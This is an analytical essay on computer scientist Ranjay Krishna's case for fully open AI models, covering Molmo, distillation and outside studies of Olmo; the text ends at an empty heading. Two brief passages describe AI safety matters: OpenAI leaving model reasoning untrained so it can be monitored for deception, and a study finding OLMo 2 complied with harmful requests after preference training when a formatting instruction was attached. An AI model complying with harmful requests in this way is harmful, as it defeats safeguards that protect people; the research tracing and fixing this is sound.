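# Ranjay Krishna's public case for fully open AI models and research

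## What Krishna has argued and what he means by fully open

Ranjay Krishna is a computer scientist at the University of Washington who builds AI systems that interpret images and video. In interviews and talks during 2025 and 2026, he argued that AI developers should publish the finished model, the data it learned from, and all the methods and code that produced it. Many companies publish none of this, and many that call their models open publish only the finished model.

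Krishna is an assistant professor at the university's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering, where he works on computer vision, language, robotics and human-computer interaction. He earned his doctorate at Stanford in 2021 under Michael Bernstein and Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of the ImageNet image dataset. He also directed PRIOR, the computer vision team at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded in 2014. There he led work on Molmo, a family of vision-language models that take text with images or video and answer in text or by marking places in the image. In March 2026, GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring him and that he would keep his university post.

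There is little public record of Krishna's views on openness. A February 2026 copy of his website lists papers, talks and courses, but no essay on the subject. The available sources are remarks to reporters at product launches, slides from a workshop talk, and one long podcast interview, Heater's *Ranjay Krishna on Why Robots Still Fail in the Real World* (1 April 2026). Even in the launch material, he is often discussing other topics. His one quotation in The AI Economy's *Ai2 Rethinks Robotics Training With a Simulation-First Approach to Physical AI* (2026), for example, is about simulation. These sources are good evidence of his views, but they do little to establish whether he is right, because in nearly all of them he was presenting his own team's work. He was sharing research openly before he made these statements. In 2016 he and colleagues published Visual Genome, a set of densely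 annotated images, which his website offers as a free download.

### What a release can contain

A model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, software repeatedly feeds the model examples, compares its output with the output the developers want, and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. Anyone with the finished weights can run and modify the model, but can learn little from them about how it was trained.

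Molmo 2, which Ai2 released in December 2025, illustrates how many choices go into training a model. Its builders joined a vision encoder, which turns each image or video frame into numbers, to an existing language model, called the language backbone, which processes those numbers together with the user's question. According to The Letter Two's *Ai2 Releases Molmo 2, an Open Video Model* (2025), they then trained the combination in two stages. The first used 60 percent image captions, 30 percent examples of pointing at things in images, and 10 percent ordinary text. The second mixed images, videos and groups of images, and the team limited the largest datasets so that they would not dominate the others. The team used about 102 datasets in all and showed the model at most 128 frames of any video. A recipe is a full account of such choices, with the settings and the code that carries them out.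 Someone who downloads only the weights cannot work out the 60-30-10 split from them.

| What the developer releases | What an outsider can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Access through the owner's service only (closed model) | Put questions to the model and study its answers | Running it independently, or looking inside it |
| The weights (open-weight model) | Run it privately, examine its internals, train it further on new data | Retraining it from the start, or tracing a behavior to the training data |
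| The weights, training data, training code and evaluations (fully open model) | All of that, plus searching the data and retraining with one ingredient changed | Whatever needs computers or equipment the outsider lacks |

Krishna reserves the word "open" for models with four components, which he listed in *Visual Reasoning will be bigger than language reasoning* (Krishna, 2025): open weights, open training data, open training code and open evaluations, meaning the tests behind a developer's performance claims.

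Real releases do not always fit neatly into one row. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), who co-wrote the first Molmo paper, describes openness as a spectrum and gives Nvidia's Nemotron models as the prime example, since Nvidia publishes much of their training data but not all of it. Few releases belong in the bottom row. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that, by the report's interpretation, the standard open-source definition requires.

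The Molmo 2 models fall into two rows. Ai2 built the versions with 4 and 8 billion weights on Qwen 3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba that Lambert classes as open-weight. It built only the 7-billion version, Molmo 2-O, on Olmo, its own fully open language model. An outsider can therefore retrace what Ai2 did to the 8-billion model, but not what Alibaba did before that. Ai2 recommends Molmo 2-O to researchers who want control over every part.

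When a model is launched as "fully open", some of its parts may not have been released yet. The Letter Two and GeekWire both reported at the December launch that Molmo 2's training code was public, while The Robot Report wrote that Ai2 planned to release it soon. The sequence is clear for MolmoBot, a robot-control model. Ai2's *MolmoBot* (2026) appeared on 11 March, and the code and data followed on 27 March.

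### Access, reproduction and speed

Speaking to Brian Heater on the Automated podcast, Krishna gave his fullest account of why openness matters. He said Ai2 publishes its datasets, models, code and training infrastructure so that other scientists can explore questions they would otherwise lack the infrastructure, data or models to study.

How far that supports full openness depends on the scientist's question. MolmoAct, a robot model that Ai2 released in August 2025, is a useful case because the amount of computing used to train it is public. The AI Economy's *Ai2 Bets on MolmoAct to Help Robots Navigate the Real World* reports that the main training run took about a day on 256 Nvidia H100 processors, and the later fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) about two hours on 64 of them. That is roughly 6,100 processor-hours against 128. A laboratory that wants the model to handle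 its own equipment can start from the weights and use something like the smaller amount. The full data and recipe are most useful to a group with enough computing for the main run, which is probably not the group Krishna had in mind. Ai2 itself says in *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) that open weights let people adapt AI to their own research and lower barriers to new tools. The exception is research about the data, such as whether it included a model's test questions. That research requires access to the data as well as the weights, but searching a dataset takes far less computing than training on it.

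Krishna's argument from reproduction supports releasing more than a model's weights. He told Heater that science gains confidence in a result only when other people reproduce it. Suppose a developer reports that a model does well because of a new ingredient in its training data. An outsider who has the weights can rerun the tests and confirm the score. To find out whether the ingredient was responsible, the outsider has to train the model again without it, which requires the data and the recipe.

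The second half of the interview contains an example, though Krishna did not present it as one. By his account, the robotics company Physical Intelligence had argued that training robots in simulation is not viable and that only data from real robots will work. Krishna's team had trained robots entirely in simulation and found that they could open doors and pick up objects in real rooms. Testing MolmoBot's weights could show that the robot works, but not that its training included no real-world recordings, or which feature of the simulated data made the difference. Once Ai2 had published 1.7 million simulated robot movements and the training code, a sceptical laboratory could run the experiment itself.

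In robotics, having the data and recipe is necessary to reproduce a result but often not sufficient. Jiafei Duan, a researcher on MolmoAct, told The AI Economy that reproduction takes a great deal of time and requires identical hardware and setups, which usually only the original builders have. Ai2 worked on simulated benchmarks for that reason. This limit matters less for language models, because those experiments run entirely on computers.

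Krishna's third argument is that AI progress slows when companies share less of their research. Until about five years ago, he told Heater, AI research had a "golden era" in which companies such as Google and Meta published what they were doing and shared infrastructure that universities could build on. Since then they have published less and have stopped publishing the ideas that work best. He said that progress may look fast but could be a lot faster, and that Ai2 was trying to fill the gap.

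This is the weakest of the three arguments as it stands. Krishna offered no figures for the decline in publishing, and nobody has measured whether openness would have brought faster progress. The mechanism is plausible, because laboratories that hide their results from each other repeat each other's work and mistakes. But companies also became more secretive as the commercial stakes rose, and a company that expected to give its results away might have spent less on getting them. It is unclear which effect is larger. The argument is also about publishing ideas, which a company can do in a paper without releasing weights or data. Even if Krishna is right about the golden era, his argument most directly supports companies going back to writing informative papers.

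The closest Krishna has come to offering evidence concerns pointing, Molmo's ability to mark the exact spot in an image that an answer refers to. At the Molmo 2 briefing in December 2025, he said that closed models, including GPT and Gemini, had since adopted the capability, and that open science was therefore pushing closed science forward too. He told GeekWire that competitors had used Ai2's data as well as the idea, and that he could tell because their models now matched Molmo's performance exactly. That inference is shaky, because a rival that saw the feature and paid for its own pointing examples might reach the same score. If the feature did spread as he describes, that gives some support to a milder claim, that open work contributes to the rest of the field.

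ImageNet seems to be the precedent Krishna has in mind. Heater asked him whether Ai2's open approach might lead to a central dataset for robotics, replacing the separate collections that companies keep private. Krishna answered that he constantly thinks about what an ImageNet moment for robots would look like, and described MolmoSpaces, a public collection of about 230,000 simulated environments, as a first attempt. To build a conference room, for example, a language model proposes the objects and where they would go, software arranges 3D models to fit, and people check that the room looks realistic. ImageNet is a good precedent for sharing data but a weaker one for releasing models, because it was a dataset that other people's models competed on.

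### The complaint about black boxes

Krishna was blunter about competitors when MolmoAct came out in August 2025. The model turns a camera image and a command in everyday language into robot arm movements. In SiliconANGLE's *Ai2 releases an open AI model that allows robots to 'plan' movements* (2025), he complained that companies' technical reports have a "big black box in the middle" labeled "transformer", the standard design of current AI models, and that beyond it "you really don't know what's going on". Speaking to The AI Economy, he named Google's Gemini, Nvidia's GR00T and Figure AI's Helix. He promised that MolmoAct would come with all its weights, data, code and evaluations.

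This was too sweeping as a description of the whole field. SiliconANGLE's own list of comparable systems includes OpenVLA, an open-source model that academic researchers commonly use. Nvidia had disclosed how many training samples and processors went into GR00T. One version of MolmoBot reuses the design of Physical Intelligence's pi-zero model, which Ai2 could hardly have done if that design were secret. Companies mostly withhold the data and the details of training. Ai2 (2026) was more careful in its June 2026 newsletter, after Krishna had left, writing that some robotics teams release weights, fewer release training data, and almost none publish enough for others to reproduce the work.

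"Black box" also has two meanings, which the launch coverage conflated. A model can be opaque because its maker won't disclose how it was built, or because nobody understands how billions of weights produce a given action. Publishing everything removes the first kind of opacity, but it can't establish SiliconANGLE's much bigger claim that MolmoAct's inner workings are transparent. MolmoAct does draw its intended path before it moves, but that is a feature of its design and would work just as well in a closed product. Krishna's team had complete access to its own simulation-trained robots and was still surprised by how well they coped with the real world, though he attributed most of the surprise to the prevailing opinion that they wouldn't.

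Full disclosure makes small facts checkable. In covering the launch of MolmoAct, The AI Economy reported that Ai2 trained the model on 26.3 million samples, while SiliconANGLE reported 18 million. A reader with the data and code can work out which figure is right, or whether the two outlets were counting different things, but would have to ask the company if the model were closed.

### Ai2's official position

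Ai2's own written definition requires slightly more than Krishna's four components. *More than open* states that "open weights alone aren't enough" and that understanding how a model behaves requires access to its training data. It adds checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training, and a running record of design decisions. Researchers can use checkpoints to find out when during training an ability or a fault appeared, which they can't determine from the final weights.

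Hanna Hajishirzi, then Ai2's senior director of AI, applied the same standard in August 2025, when OpenAI released models with downloadable weights. In a statement reported by GeekWire, she welcomed the release and said that meaningful progress also needs open data, transparent training methods, intermediate checkpoints and shared evaluations. OpenAI had described the models' architecture in some detail, but said only that the training data focused on science and technical subjects, coding and general knowledge. It had also avoided directly training the models' written reasoning, so that outside researchers could monitor it for deception and misuse, and it put up $500,000 for a contest to find new safety problems. Researchers can therefore learn some useful things from weights alone, and Hajishirzi's standard matters most when they want to know where a behavior came from.

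Since Krishna's departure, Ai2 has relied more on trust as an argument for openness. In its July 2026 statement, it argues that trust comes from letting independent researchers examine the evidence, instead of relying on a developer's assurances. A developer can allow this examination, but someone still has to do it, which takes skill, time and usually money. A public dataset that no one has studied gives little more assurance than a private one. Ai2 reported in its newsletter that MolmoAct 2 and its accompanying files were downloaded more than 400,000 times in about a month, but readers cannot tell from that figure how many people audited the training data and how many ran the demo.

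Krishna's classification has one category that the institute's definition lacks. On his 2025 slides, he labeled "distilled" models, which are trained on another model's outputs, separately from open models, open-weight models and models available only as a service.

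## Why he objects to distilling closed models, and what the Molmo experiments show

To distill a closed vision-language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4V, developers use a program to send it a large set of images, ask for a detailed description of each and save the replies. They then train their own model on the pairs of images and descriptions, so that it learns to predict the closed model's wording. They can do this without access to the closed model's weights. With enough pairs, the new model describes images much as the closed one does, errors and habits included.

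By 2024 many developers of open vision-language models were distilling closed ones. *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024), which Krishna co-wrote, objected that this taught researchers how to copy a good vision-language model but not how to build one from scratch.

Krishna made a different objection at the Molmo 2 briefing in December 2025. According to The Letter Two, he said many open-weight models from China, such as Qwen, "do distill from GPT and other sources". He argued that this makes their behavior hard to explain, because outsiders don't know what data they or the models they copied were trained on.

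His claim about Qwen may be true, but he gave no evidence for it in the reported remarks, and Deitke and colleagues had been more cautious in the first Molmo paper. In a chart comparing the openness of models, they marked the training data of several systems as "distilled", but that of Qwen2-VL, the Qwen vision-language model of the time, as "closed". Alibaba has not published the data, so outsiders can't search it.

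The general argument about opacity is also weaker when a developer publishes the distilled data, because anyone can then read every caption the model learned from. They still can't find out why the closed model wrote a particular caption, but a human annotator's reasoning is hidden too. In practice, however, another laboratory can hire annotators and give them the same instructions, whereas the owner of a closed model can change or withdraw it at any time.

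### Spoken captions instead of copied ones

For Molmo, Ai2 paid people to describe images aloud. Annotators who type tend to mention a few obvious things and stop, and they can paste in a closed model's answer without anyone noticing. Speaking is faster, and the recording is evidence that a person did the work. Each annotator talked for at least 60 seconds, later 90, guided by seven questions on topics such as the objects, their positions, any text and the background. Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model given only the transcripts turned them into tidy captions. This produced 712,000 captioned images, with captions averaging 196 words, compared with 11 in COCO, a standard older dataset.

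The captions were one of seven datasets that the team named PixMo. For another, annotators marked objects in 223,000 images, producing 2.3 million examples of pointing. They also used a language model to help write 162,000 questions and answers about 73,000 images. The other four datasets were largely synthetic and included 826,000 pictures of clocks and watches and 255,000 charts, tables and documents.

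The largest Molmo model, with 72 billion weights, did very well in the team's own tests. About 870 people compared answers from 27 models and gave more than 325,000 ratings. On the resulting scale, which works like chess ratings, Molmo scored 1077 and GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 1079. Molmo also had the highest average score on 11 benchmarks, 81.2, compared with 79.4 for the largest Qwen2-VL and 78.5 for GPT-4o.

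Both results somewhat overstate Molmo's performance. One of the 11 benchmarks was a counting test the team had built, and counting was Molmo's specialty. Without that test, the averages are 81.8 for Qwen2-VL, 80.8 for Molmo and 80.4 for GPT-4o. On Chatbot Arena, an independent site where users vote on answers, Molmo scored 1115, about level with Qwen2-VL and nearly 100 points below GPT-4o. Deitke and colleagues suggested that their own study had included more of the counting and description questions that suit Molmo. Even so, Molmo was about as good as the best open-weight model of its day, without having been trained on a closed model's descriptions of images.

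### The same images, captioned by people and by GPT-4o

A strong model built without distillation shows that distillation isn't necessary. Testing whether distillation does harm requires changing only the source of the captions. Deitke and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter Molmo by having GPT-4o caption the same PixMo images and training a second version on those captions.

| Captions used in training | Average on 11 benchmarks | Caption quality score |
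|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | not measured |
| ShareGPT4V and 4o, an existing distilled set (158,000 images) | 74.9 | 36.3 |
| A quarter of PixMo, captioned by people (178,000 images) | 76.3 | 51.6 |
| All of PixMo, captioned by people (712,000 images) | 76.9 | 54.1 |
| All of PixMo, captioned by GPT-4o | 77.5 | 52.9 |

The bottom two rows are nearly equal. GPT-4o's captions gave slightly better benchmark results, and the human captions a slightly better caption score. That score compares a model's captions with people's spoken descriptions, so it probably favors the version trained on such descriptions. In a separate preference study with 500 questions per pair of models, the GPT-4o version won 55 percent of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. Ties were common in that study, making up about 60 percent of the comparisons between the standard Molmo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example.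 If ties were similarly common for the GPT-4o version, its 55 percent share of the rest could easily be chance.

This is good support for the argument about knowledge, because the team showed that people could do the captioning with little or no loss, and published how. The results are also evidence against the idea that distillation makes a model perform worse. GPT-4o's captions did well on PixMo's images, so the existing distilled set more likely did badly because of a less varied choice of images and an older captioning model. Deitke and colleagues conceded that distilling from proprietary models "might be effective", but argued that researchers still need to know how to manage without it.

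The experiment measured only accuracy and preference, so it did not test Krishna's point about opacity. The team's two models differed only in who wrote the captions, which made them well suited to such a test. Researchers could have picked recurring errors in each model and tried to trace them to the training data.

### Molmo 2 and the Qwen backbone

Molmo 2 extended the method to video. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how annotators narrated short clips from 104,000 videos and then summarized each whole video. The team had the first Molmo describe individual frames, and a language model merged those descriptions with the narration. The finished captions average 924 words. In a test, a smaller model got a caption score of 22.1 when trained on the narration alone and 35.5 when trained on the merged captions. So Ai2 gained a lot from training one model on another's output.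 It objects to closed teachers, and here the teacher was a model whose image training data Ai2 had published.

Krishna highlighted two comparisons at the briefing, and both need correcting. He said that Molmo 2 matched Meta's PerceptionLM with far less data, which The Letter Two reported as 9.19 million videos against 72.5 million. The datasets listed by Clark and colleagues contain only about 2.8 million videos. Those datasets total roughly 9.3 million training examples, including images and plain text, so the 9.19 million figure is probably a count of examples rather than videos. The performance claim is correct, since the 8-billion-weight Molmo 2 averaged 63.1 on the video benchmarks and PerceptionLM's 8-billion version averaged 56.2. But the two models differ in too many ways to credit the gap to the data alone.

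He also said that "our 7B model" now beat the previous year's 72-billion-weight model. On the paper's average for single images, the new 8-billion-weight model did narrowly beat the old one, 81.7 to 81.2, but Molmo 2-O, the only new model with 7 billion weights, scored 79.7. Getting that close with a tenth of the weights is still impressive. Krishna credited the quality of the data, but Ai2 had also switched to a newer language backbone and vision encoder.

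Molmo 2 was strongest at locating things. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 38.4 at marking when and where something happens in a video, compared with 20.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Molmo 2 trailed the best open-weight models on long videos, text-heavy images and reasoning. It scored 58.9 on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about pictures, while the best open-weight model of similar size scored 81.2. Clark and colleagues attributed the weakness on long videos to a shortage of open training data and of computing power, and suggested that a lack of reasoning examples might explain the low reasoning scores.

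At the same briefing, Krishna said that "all of the training data is publicly available". The components of two Molmo 2 models show how far that is true.

| Part | Molmo 2 8B | Are its training data public? | Molmo 2-O 7B | Are its training data public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | SigLIP 2 | No | SigLIP 2 | No |
| Language backbone | Qwen 3 | No | Olmo 3 | Yes |
| Image, video and text data added by Ai2 | Molmo 2 datasets, PixMo, Tulu and academic sets | Yes | The same | Yes |

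His statement is right about the data Ai2 added but wrong about the parts Ai2 started from. Google has not released the web images and text it used to train SigLIP 2, so even Molmo 2-O has one part that outsiders can't reproduce. Ai2 could probably have avoided this. In the first Molmo paper, Deitke and colleagues tried MetaCLIP, an encoder with public training data, and got a benchmark average of 77.2, against 76.9 with their usual encoder from OpenAI. They wrote that they should have made MetaCLIP their default.

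The Qwen backbone is a bigger problem for Krishna's argument. If he is right that Qwen models distill from GPT, and if that includes the Qwen 3 language models, then the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Molmo 2 indirectly contain some of GPT's behavior. Qwen's training data are secret whether or not he is right, so someone who finds an odd behavior in Molmo 2 8B can search everything Ai2 added and still not know whether it came from Qwen.

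Molmo 2-O largely solves this, but it scored 59.7 on the video average, 3.4 points below the 8-billion-parameter Qwen version. The gap was largest on long videos, although Molmo 2-O did slightly better on one video-counting test. The two models share an encoder, added data and training method, so most of the difference should come from the language backbone, though the Qwen version is also slightly larger. The lower score seems acceptable for a researcher studying where behavior comes from, but not for someone who just wants the best free video model.

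### What "without distillation" covers

Closed models helped make the training data for both generations of Molmo. For PixMo's charts and documents, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code that drew the images, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini helped produce the questions and answers about them. For one of the Molmo 2 datasets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted answers to 140,000 questions about videos. It worked from captions written by an early version of Molmo 2, and annotators accepted the drafts or asked for changes.

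The team used these models only for text, and the papers treat them as text-only. Both Claude models can interpret images, though, and the papers rank them against Molmo on image tests. "Without distillation" therefore means that no closed model described pictures or videos for Molmo to learn from. Closed models still wrote some of the training text, so Clark and colleagues go too far when they write that "all our data is constructed without distilling from proprietary models".

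This help affected the results. Deitke and colleagues removed PixMo datasets one at a time from the later stage of training. Removing the charts and documents lowered the benchmark average the most, from 76.9 to 75.8, while removing the human pointing data lowered it to 76.2.

Deitke and colleagues defended the practice in an appendix. They acknowledged that it left their data pipeline partly closed, but expected open language models to become good enough to replace the closed ones. They argued that using one vision-language model to build another, by contrast, is circular and can never lead to a fully open system. Their expectation about language models is reasonable, but their claim about vision-language models is too strong, because a developer could also replace a closed vision-language model once a good open one exists. Ai2 did something close to that when it used Molmo to help caption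 the videos for Molmo 2.

### MolmoWeb's closed teacher

MolmoWeb, which Ai2 released in March 2026, relies much more heavily on closed models. It is an agent that operates a web browser by looking at a screenshot, writing a short thought and choosing the next action, such as clicking at a particular spot. Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (*MolmoWeb*, 2026) trained it on recordings of completed web tasks. People made about 36,000 of these recordings.

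Agents built on Google's Gemini models recorded another 105,000. These agents read a page's accessibility tree, a text outline of its buttons, links and contents, and picked an element to click or type in. Software saved a screenshot at each step and converted the agent's choice into a position on the screen. MolmoWeb learned to produce the same action from the screenshot. Recordings by Gemini agents made up 55 percent of the training mix. Human recordings, including short clips cut from them, made up 23 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 also wrote 3.8 million of the examples used to train MolmoWeb to find things on a page.

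This is distillation from a closed model in the ordinary sense of the word. Gupta and colleagues call Gemini the teacher and MolmoWeb the student. They claim only to have avoided distilling from "proprietary vision-based web agents", meaning closed agents that work from screenshots. Even so, GPT-4o examined screenshots in one of their two main pipelines to judge whether each step of a task was complete.

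The 8-billion-parameter MolmoWeb completed 78.2 percent of tasks on WebVoyager, a test on live websites. Fara-7B, an open-weight agent from Microsoft, completed 73.5 percent, and the Gemini agent that served as MolmoWeb's teacher completed 85.6 percent. Ai2 published the recordings, so other researchers can train on them without paying for Gemini.

Gupta and colleagues also compared the two kinds of recordings directly. They collected 2,700 from people and 2,700 from the closed-model agents, using the same task instructions, and trained a model on each set. The model trained on human recordings completed 35.4 percent of WebVoyager tasks, while the one trained on the agents' recordings completed 53.0 percent and also scored higher on the two other tests. In a larger experiment, adding 28,000 human recordings to 106,000 synthetic ones raised the WebVoyager score only from 67.8 to 68.5 and slightly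 lowered the score on another test.

People may still be able to produce good training data for web agents. The annotators wandered around unfamiliar sites, while the Gemini agents could read the page's structure and took more direct routes, so cleaner human recordings might close some of the gap. But people were a poor substitute for Gemini at browsing in this comparison. That result is much less favorable to Krishna's position than the caption experiment, which showed that people could replace GPT-4o at describing pictures.

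### The case for distillation

Distillation is also cheaper and faster. PixMo's captions required 1.3 million recordings of at least a minute each, or more than 21,000 hours of speech, not counting the time to check them. A program can request the same number of captions from a closed model without anyone having to recruit or train annotators. A university group with a small budget may have to choose between a distilled dataset and none. Closed laboratories also object to distillation, but on security grounds, which are separate from Krishna's objection.

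Krishna has used distillation in his own research. He co-wrote *Distilling Step-by-Step* (2023), in which a small language model learned from the answers and written reasoning of PaLM, a Google model whose weights were not public. He also co-wrote *Visual Program Distillation* (2024), which trained a vision-language model on reasoning steps taken from programs written by a language model. These papers are consistent with his later view that the field needs other ways to build strong models, but they suggest that he doesn't oppose distillation in general.

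Avoiding distillation is also a separate choice from being open. Microsoft said it trained MAI-Thinking-1, announced in June 2026, without third-party distillation. A company can truthfully say that while keeping a model's weights, data and recipe private. LLaVA-OneVision is one of the systems that Deitke and colleagues marked as distilled, yet its developers published both its weights and its training data, including the parts that a closed model had generated.

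## What others have done with the open releases, and what sustains them

If Krishna is right about full openness, researchers outside Ai2 should be doing work they couldn't have done with weights alone. Krishna said in December 2025 that people had downloaded Molmo more than three million times, according to The Letter Two, but download counts can't show whether such work is happening, and one user can download a model many times.

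Ai2 reported more than 400,000 downloads of the robot model MolmoAct 2 and its files in its June 2026 newsletter, but that figure first appeared on 28 May, in an update to Ai2's *MolmoAct 2* (2026) that also announced the release of the full training code and data. The downloads therefore came before outsiders had everything they needed to retrain the model. They show demand for the weights and the datasets that Ai2 had posted on 5 May.

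### A model that tracks salmon

Specific projects are better evidence. Fisheries managers count migrating salmon with underwater sonar cameras to help set fishing quotas. Existing software finds the fish in each frame and joins the sightings into tracks, but it makes more mistakes in new rivers or changed conditions. Fixing it takes new annotations and machine-learning skills that many fisheries staff lack. In *Teach a Molmo2Fish*, Van Brunt, Kay and Beery (2026) tried to build a model that people could correct in everyday language, for example by telling it that it had missed a fish.

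They started from Molmo 2, which could follow objects in ordinary video but was almost useless on sonar. They trained it further on footage from a public collection of about 1,500 annotated sonar videos. To save computing power, they left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of added ones. The model's tracking accuracy rose from 5 percent to 74 percent.

The corrections worked less well. Molmo2Fish improved the conventional software's tracks at three of the four river sites, but it barely improved its own best tracks, which went from 73.7 to 74.7 percent even when the prompt described the mistakes in detail. The model remains a research project that nobody has deployed, according to Ai2's *How Molmo 2's open release helped an MIT researcher rethink fish tracking*.

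Van Brunt could probably have done the sonar project with Molmo 2's weights alone. The project needed a model that already handled language and tracking and was small enough to train, and Van Brunt told Ai2 that Molmo 2 was "by far the most suitable model I found". Van Brunt didn't train on Molmo 2's original data, but looking through it helped in preparing the sonar data, and the published code made the model easier to adapt. Without the data and code, the work would have involved more trial and error. The project supports Krishna's argument about access, but most of the benefit came from the weights.

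### Three studies of Olmo

In its July 2026 statement, Ai2 cited outside research on its Olmo language models, including studies of drug names, inflated test scores and bias in medicine. It said that "a fully open model was essential" in every case, but the papers show that this is an overstatement.

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied how an early Olmo model represents a patient's gender and race. They had the model write 1,000 descriptions of imaginary patients for each disease. Women made up 94 percent of its multiple sclerosis patients, compared with about 76 percent of real patients in the United States. They then ran the model on the sentence "The patient is Male", copied the values it computed at one middle layer, and inserted them while it was writing about multiple sclerosis. When they multiplied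 these values by two or more, every description was of a man.

They used a similar technique to assign a gender or race to patients in 1,000 hospital summaries that mentioned anxiety. The model judged patients to be at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often when the team made them female instead of male, and 8.25 points more often when it made them Black instead of white. Both gaps varied a lot with the wording of the question.

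This requires reading and changing the model's internal values, which someone who can only send questions to a model can't do. Byron Wallace, one of the researchers, said in Ai2's *Clinical NLP using Olmo* (2025) that they needed an open model "so that we could access weights and activations", meaning those internal values. An open-weight model would have been enough, because the work doesn't require any training data. The team would have needed that data if it had gone on to ask which texts had caused the model's skewed picture of patients.

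The study of test scores did depend on the data. Developers try to keep benchmark questions out of training data, usually by searching for matching strings of text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training examples that pose the same problem in different words. They searched all of Olmo 3's data from the later stages of training and a 1 percent sample of the rest, about 260 gigabytes in total. They used software to find passages close in meaning to each question and a language model to judge the closest matches.

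They found such duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 percent of the CodeForces competition problems they checked. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates. They also found that the data for one stage of training contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle test. The Olmo team has since fixed that error.

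Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether reworded duplicates of test questions inflate scores by training three models on 10,000 examples each. When 500 of those examples were rewritten questions from half of MuSR, a reasoning test, the models scored about 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models trained without the duplicates. However, part of Olmo's gap arose because the version trained without duplicates got worse during training, and in a separate experiment rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles gave almost no benefit. Training on duplicates of MBPP problems also raised the score on a different programming test from 55.3 to 67.0, which looks more like real learning than inflation.

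Two of the three models were Qwen models with secret training data, so the training experiment didn't need a fully open model. The search did need one, so it is good support for Krishna's insistence on releasing data. But a developer that releases its data risks having its model singled out as contaminated, because nobody can run the same search on a closed model. Spiesberger and colleagues warned that treating Olmo as unusually contaminated would create "a perverse incentive against transparency".

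The drug-name study falls in between. Many drug names have endings that mark their class, such as "-cillin" for a family of antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' answers depend on information about individual drugs or on these endings. For 653 real drugs, they replaced the distinctive part of the name, the class marker, or both with nonsense, and measured how the answers changed. If a model gives much the same answers for the invented "dimicillin" as for ampicillin, it is relying on the ending. The table shows how many drugs fell into each group when the models answered multiple-choice questions about definitions.

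| Model | Relied on the whole name | Relied mainly on the class marker | No reliable difference from nonsense | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 115 | 120 | 384 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 157 | 206 | 250 | 40 |
| Meditron3 7B, a medical version of Qwen2.5 | 152 | 204 | 242 | 55 |

The Qwen results show that this part of the study works on open-weight models. Mo and colleagues needed Olmo for two further steps. They counted how often each drug appeared in its training data and used its checkpoints to follow the two kinds of knowledge through training. The model learned the class markers early and individual drugs later.

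Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) says the study shows where the shortcut comes from, but the evidence for that is thin. Olmo relied more on the class marker for rarer drugs, but the correlation was weak (−0.21) in the multiple-choice test and close to zero (−0.06) with open-ended questions. A firmer answer would require changing how often the names appear in the training data and retraining the model.

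### Has anyone retrained the models?

Krishna's best reason for releasing more than weights is reproducibility, so it matters whether outsiders have repeated Ai2's training. No outside group appears to have published a retraining of a complete Molmo model. The nearest equivalent for Olmo came from the chip company AMD, which trained a model with 1 billion weights from scratch using Olmo's design and training setup. The Letter Two's *AMD Unveils OLMo, Its First Fully Open 1B-Parameter LLM Series* (2024) reported that AMD used a subset of Ai2's public training text. But AMD used less than half as much text as Ai2 had and made other changes, so its work did not check Ai2's result.

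Repeating a single stage is much cheaper, and researchers have learned more from it. Xiao and Aranguri studied preference training, a late stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Their paper, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. They found that OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests before preference training but often complied afterwards if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

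Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,000 pairs by how closely each matched this change in behavior. They removed the top 30,000 and repeated the training stage from Ai2's earlier checkpoint. Harmful responses fell by 63 percent compared with a model they retrained on the unaltered data. The answers in the dataset came from twenty language models, and leaving out those from the worst four cut harmful responses by 84 percent.

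This is the clearest case for full openness, because the researchers needed the data, the checkpoint and the training method together. It also complicates Krishna's complaint that training on other models' outputs makes behavior hard to explain. The training answers were synthetic, but researchers could still trace a fault to particular models because Ai2 had published the data and recorded which model generated which answers.

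Having the data doesn't guarantee an explanation, though. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes attempts to remove unwanted behaviors by filtering the data for another stage of Olmo's training. The filtering methods often did worse than deleting examples at random. Researchers can also use Ai2's data without its model. For *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire mostly used Ai2's preference data to train Meta's Llama models.

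University researchers have also used the data without retraining anything. Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty of Georgia Tech wanted to know which kinds of writing support a model's social reasoning. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how they sampled 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents in Olmo 3's training data and estimated how much each had shaped the model's answers. Literature and conversation had an unusually large influence. When they made Olmo "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, its score on a social-reasoning test fell further than when it unlearned literary documents chosen at random. The study needed access to the training data as well as the weights, which is the kind of access Krishna had in mind.

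Ai2's releases gave the researchers models they could examine, but most of these projects also relied on closed models. Claude models wrote correction prompts for Molmo2Fish, supplied worked solutions for the benchmark study and judged answers in the drug study, while GPT-5-mini scored Goodfire's results.

### Did closed models copy pointing from Molmo?

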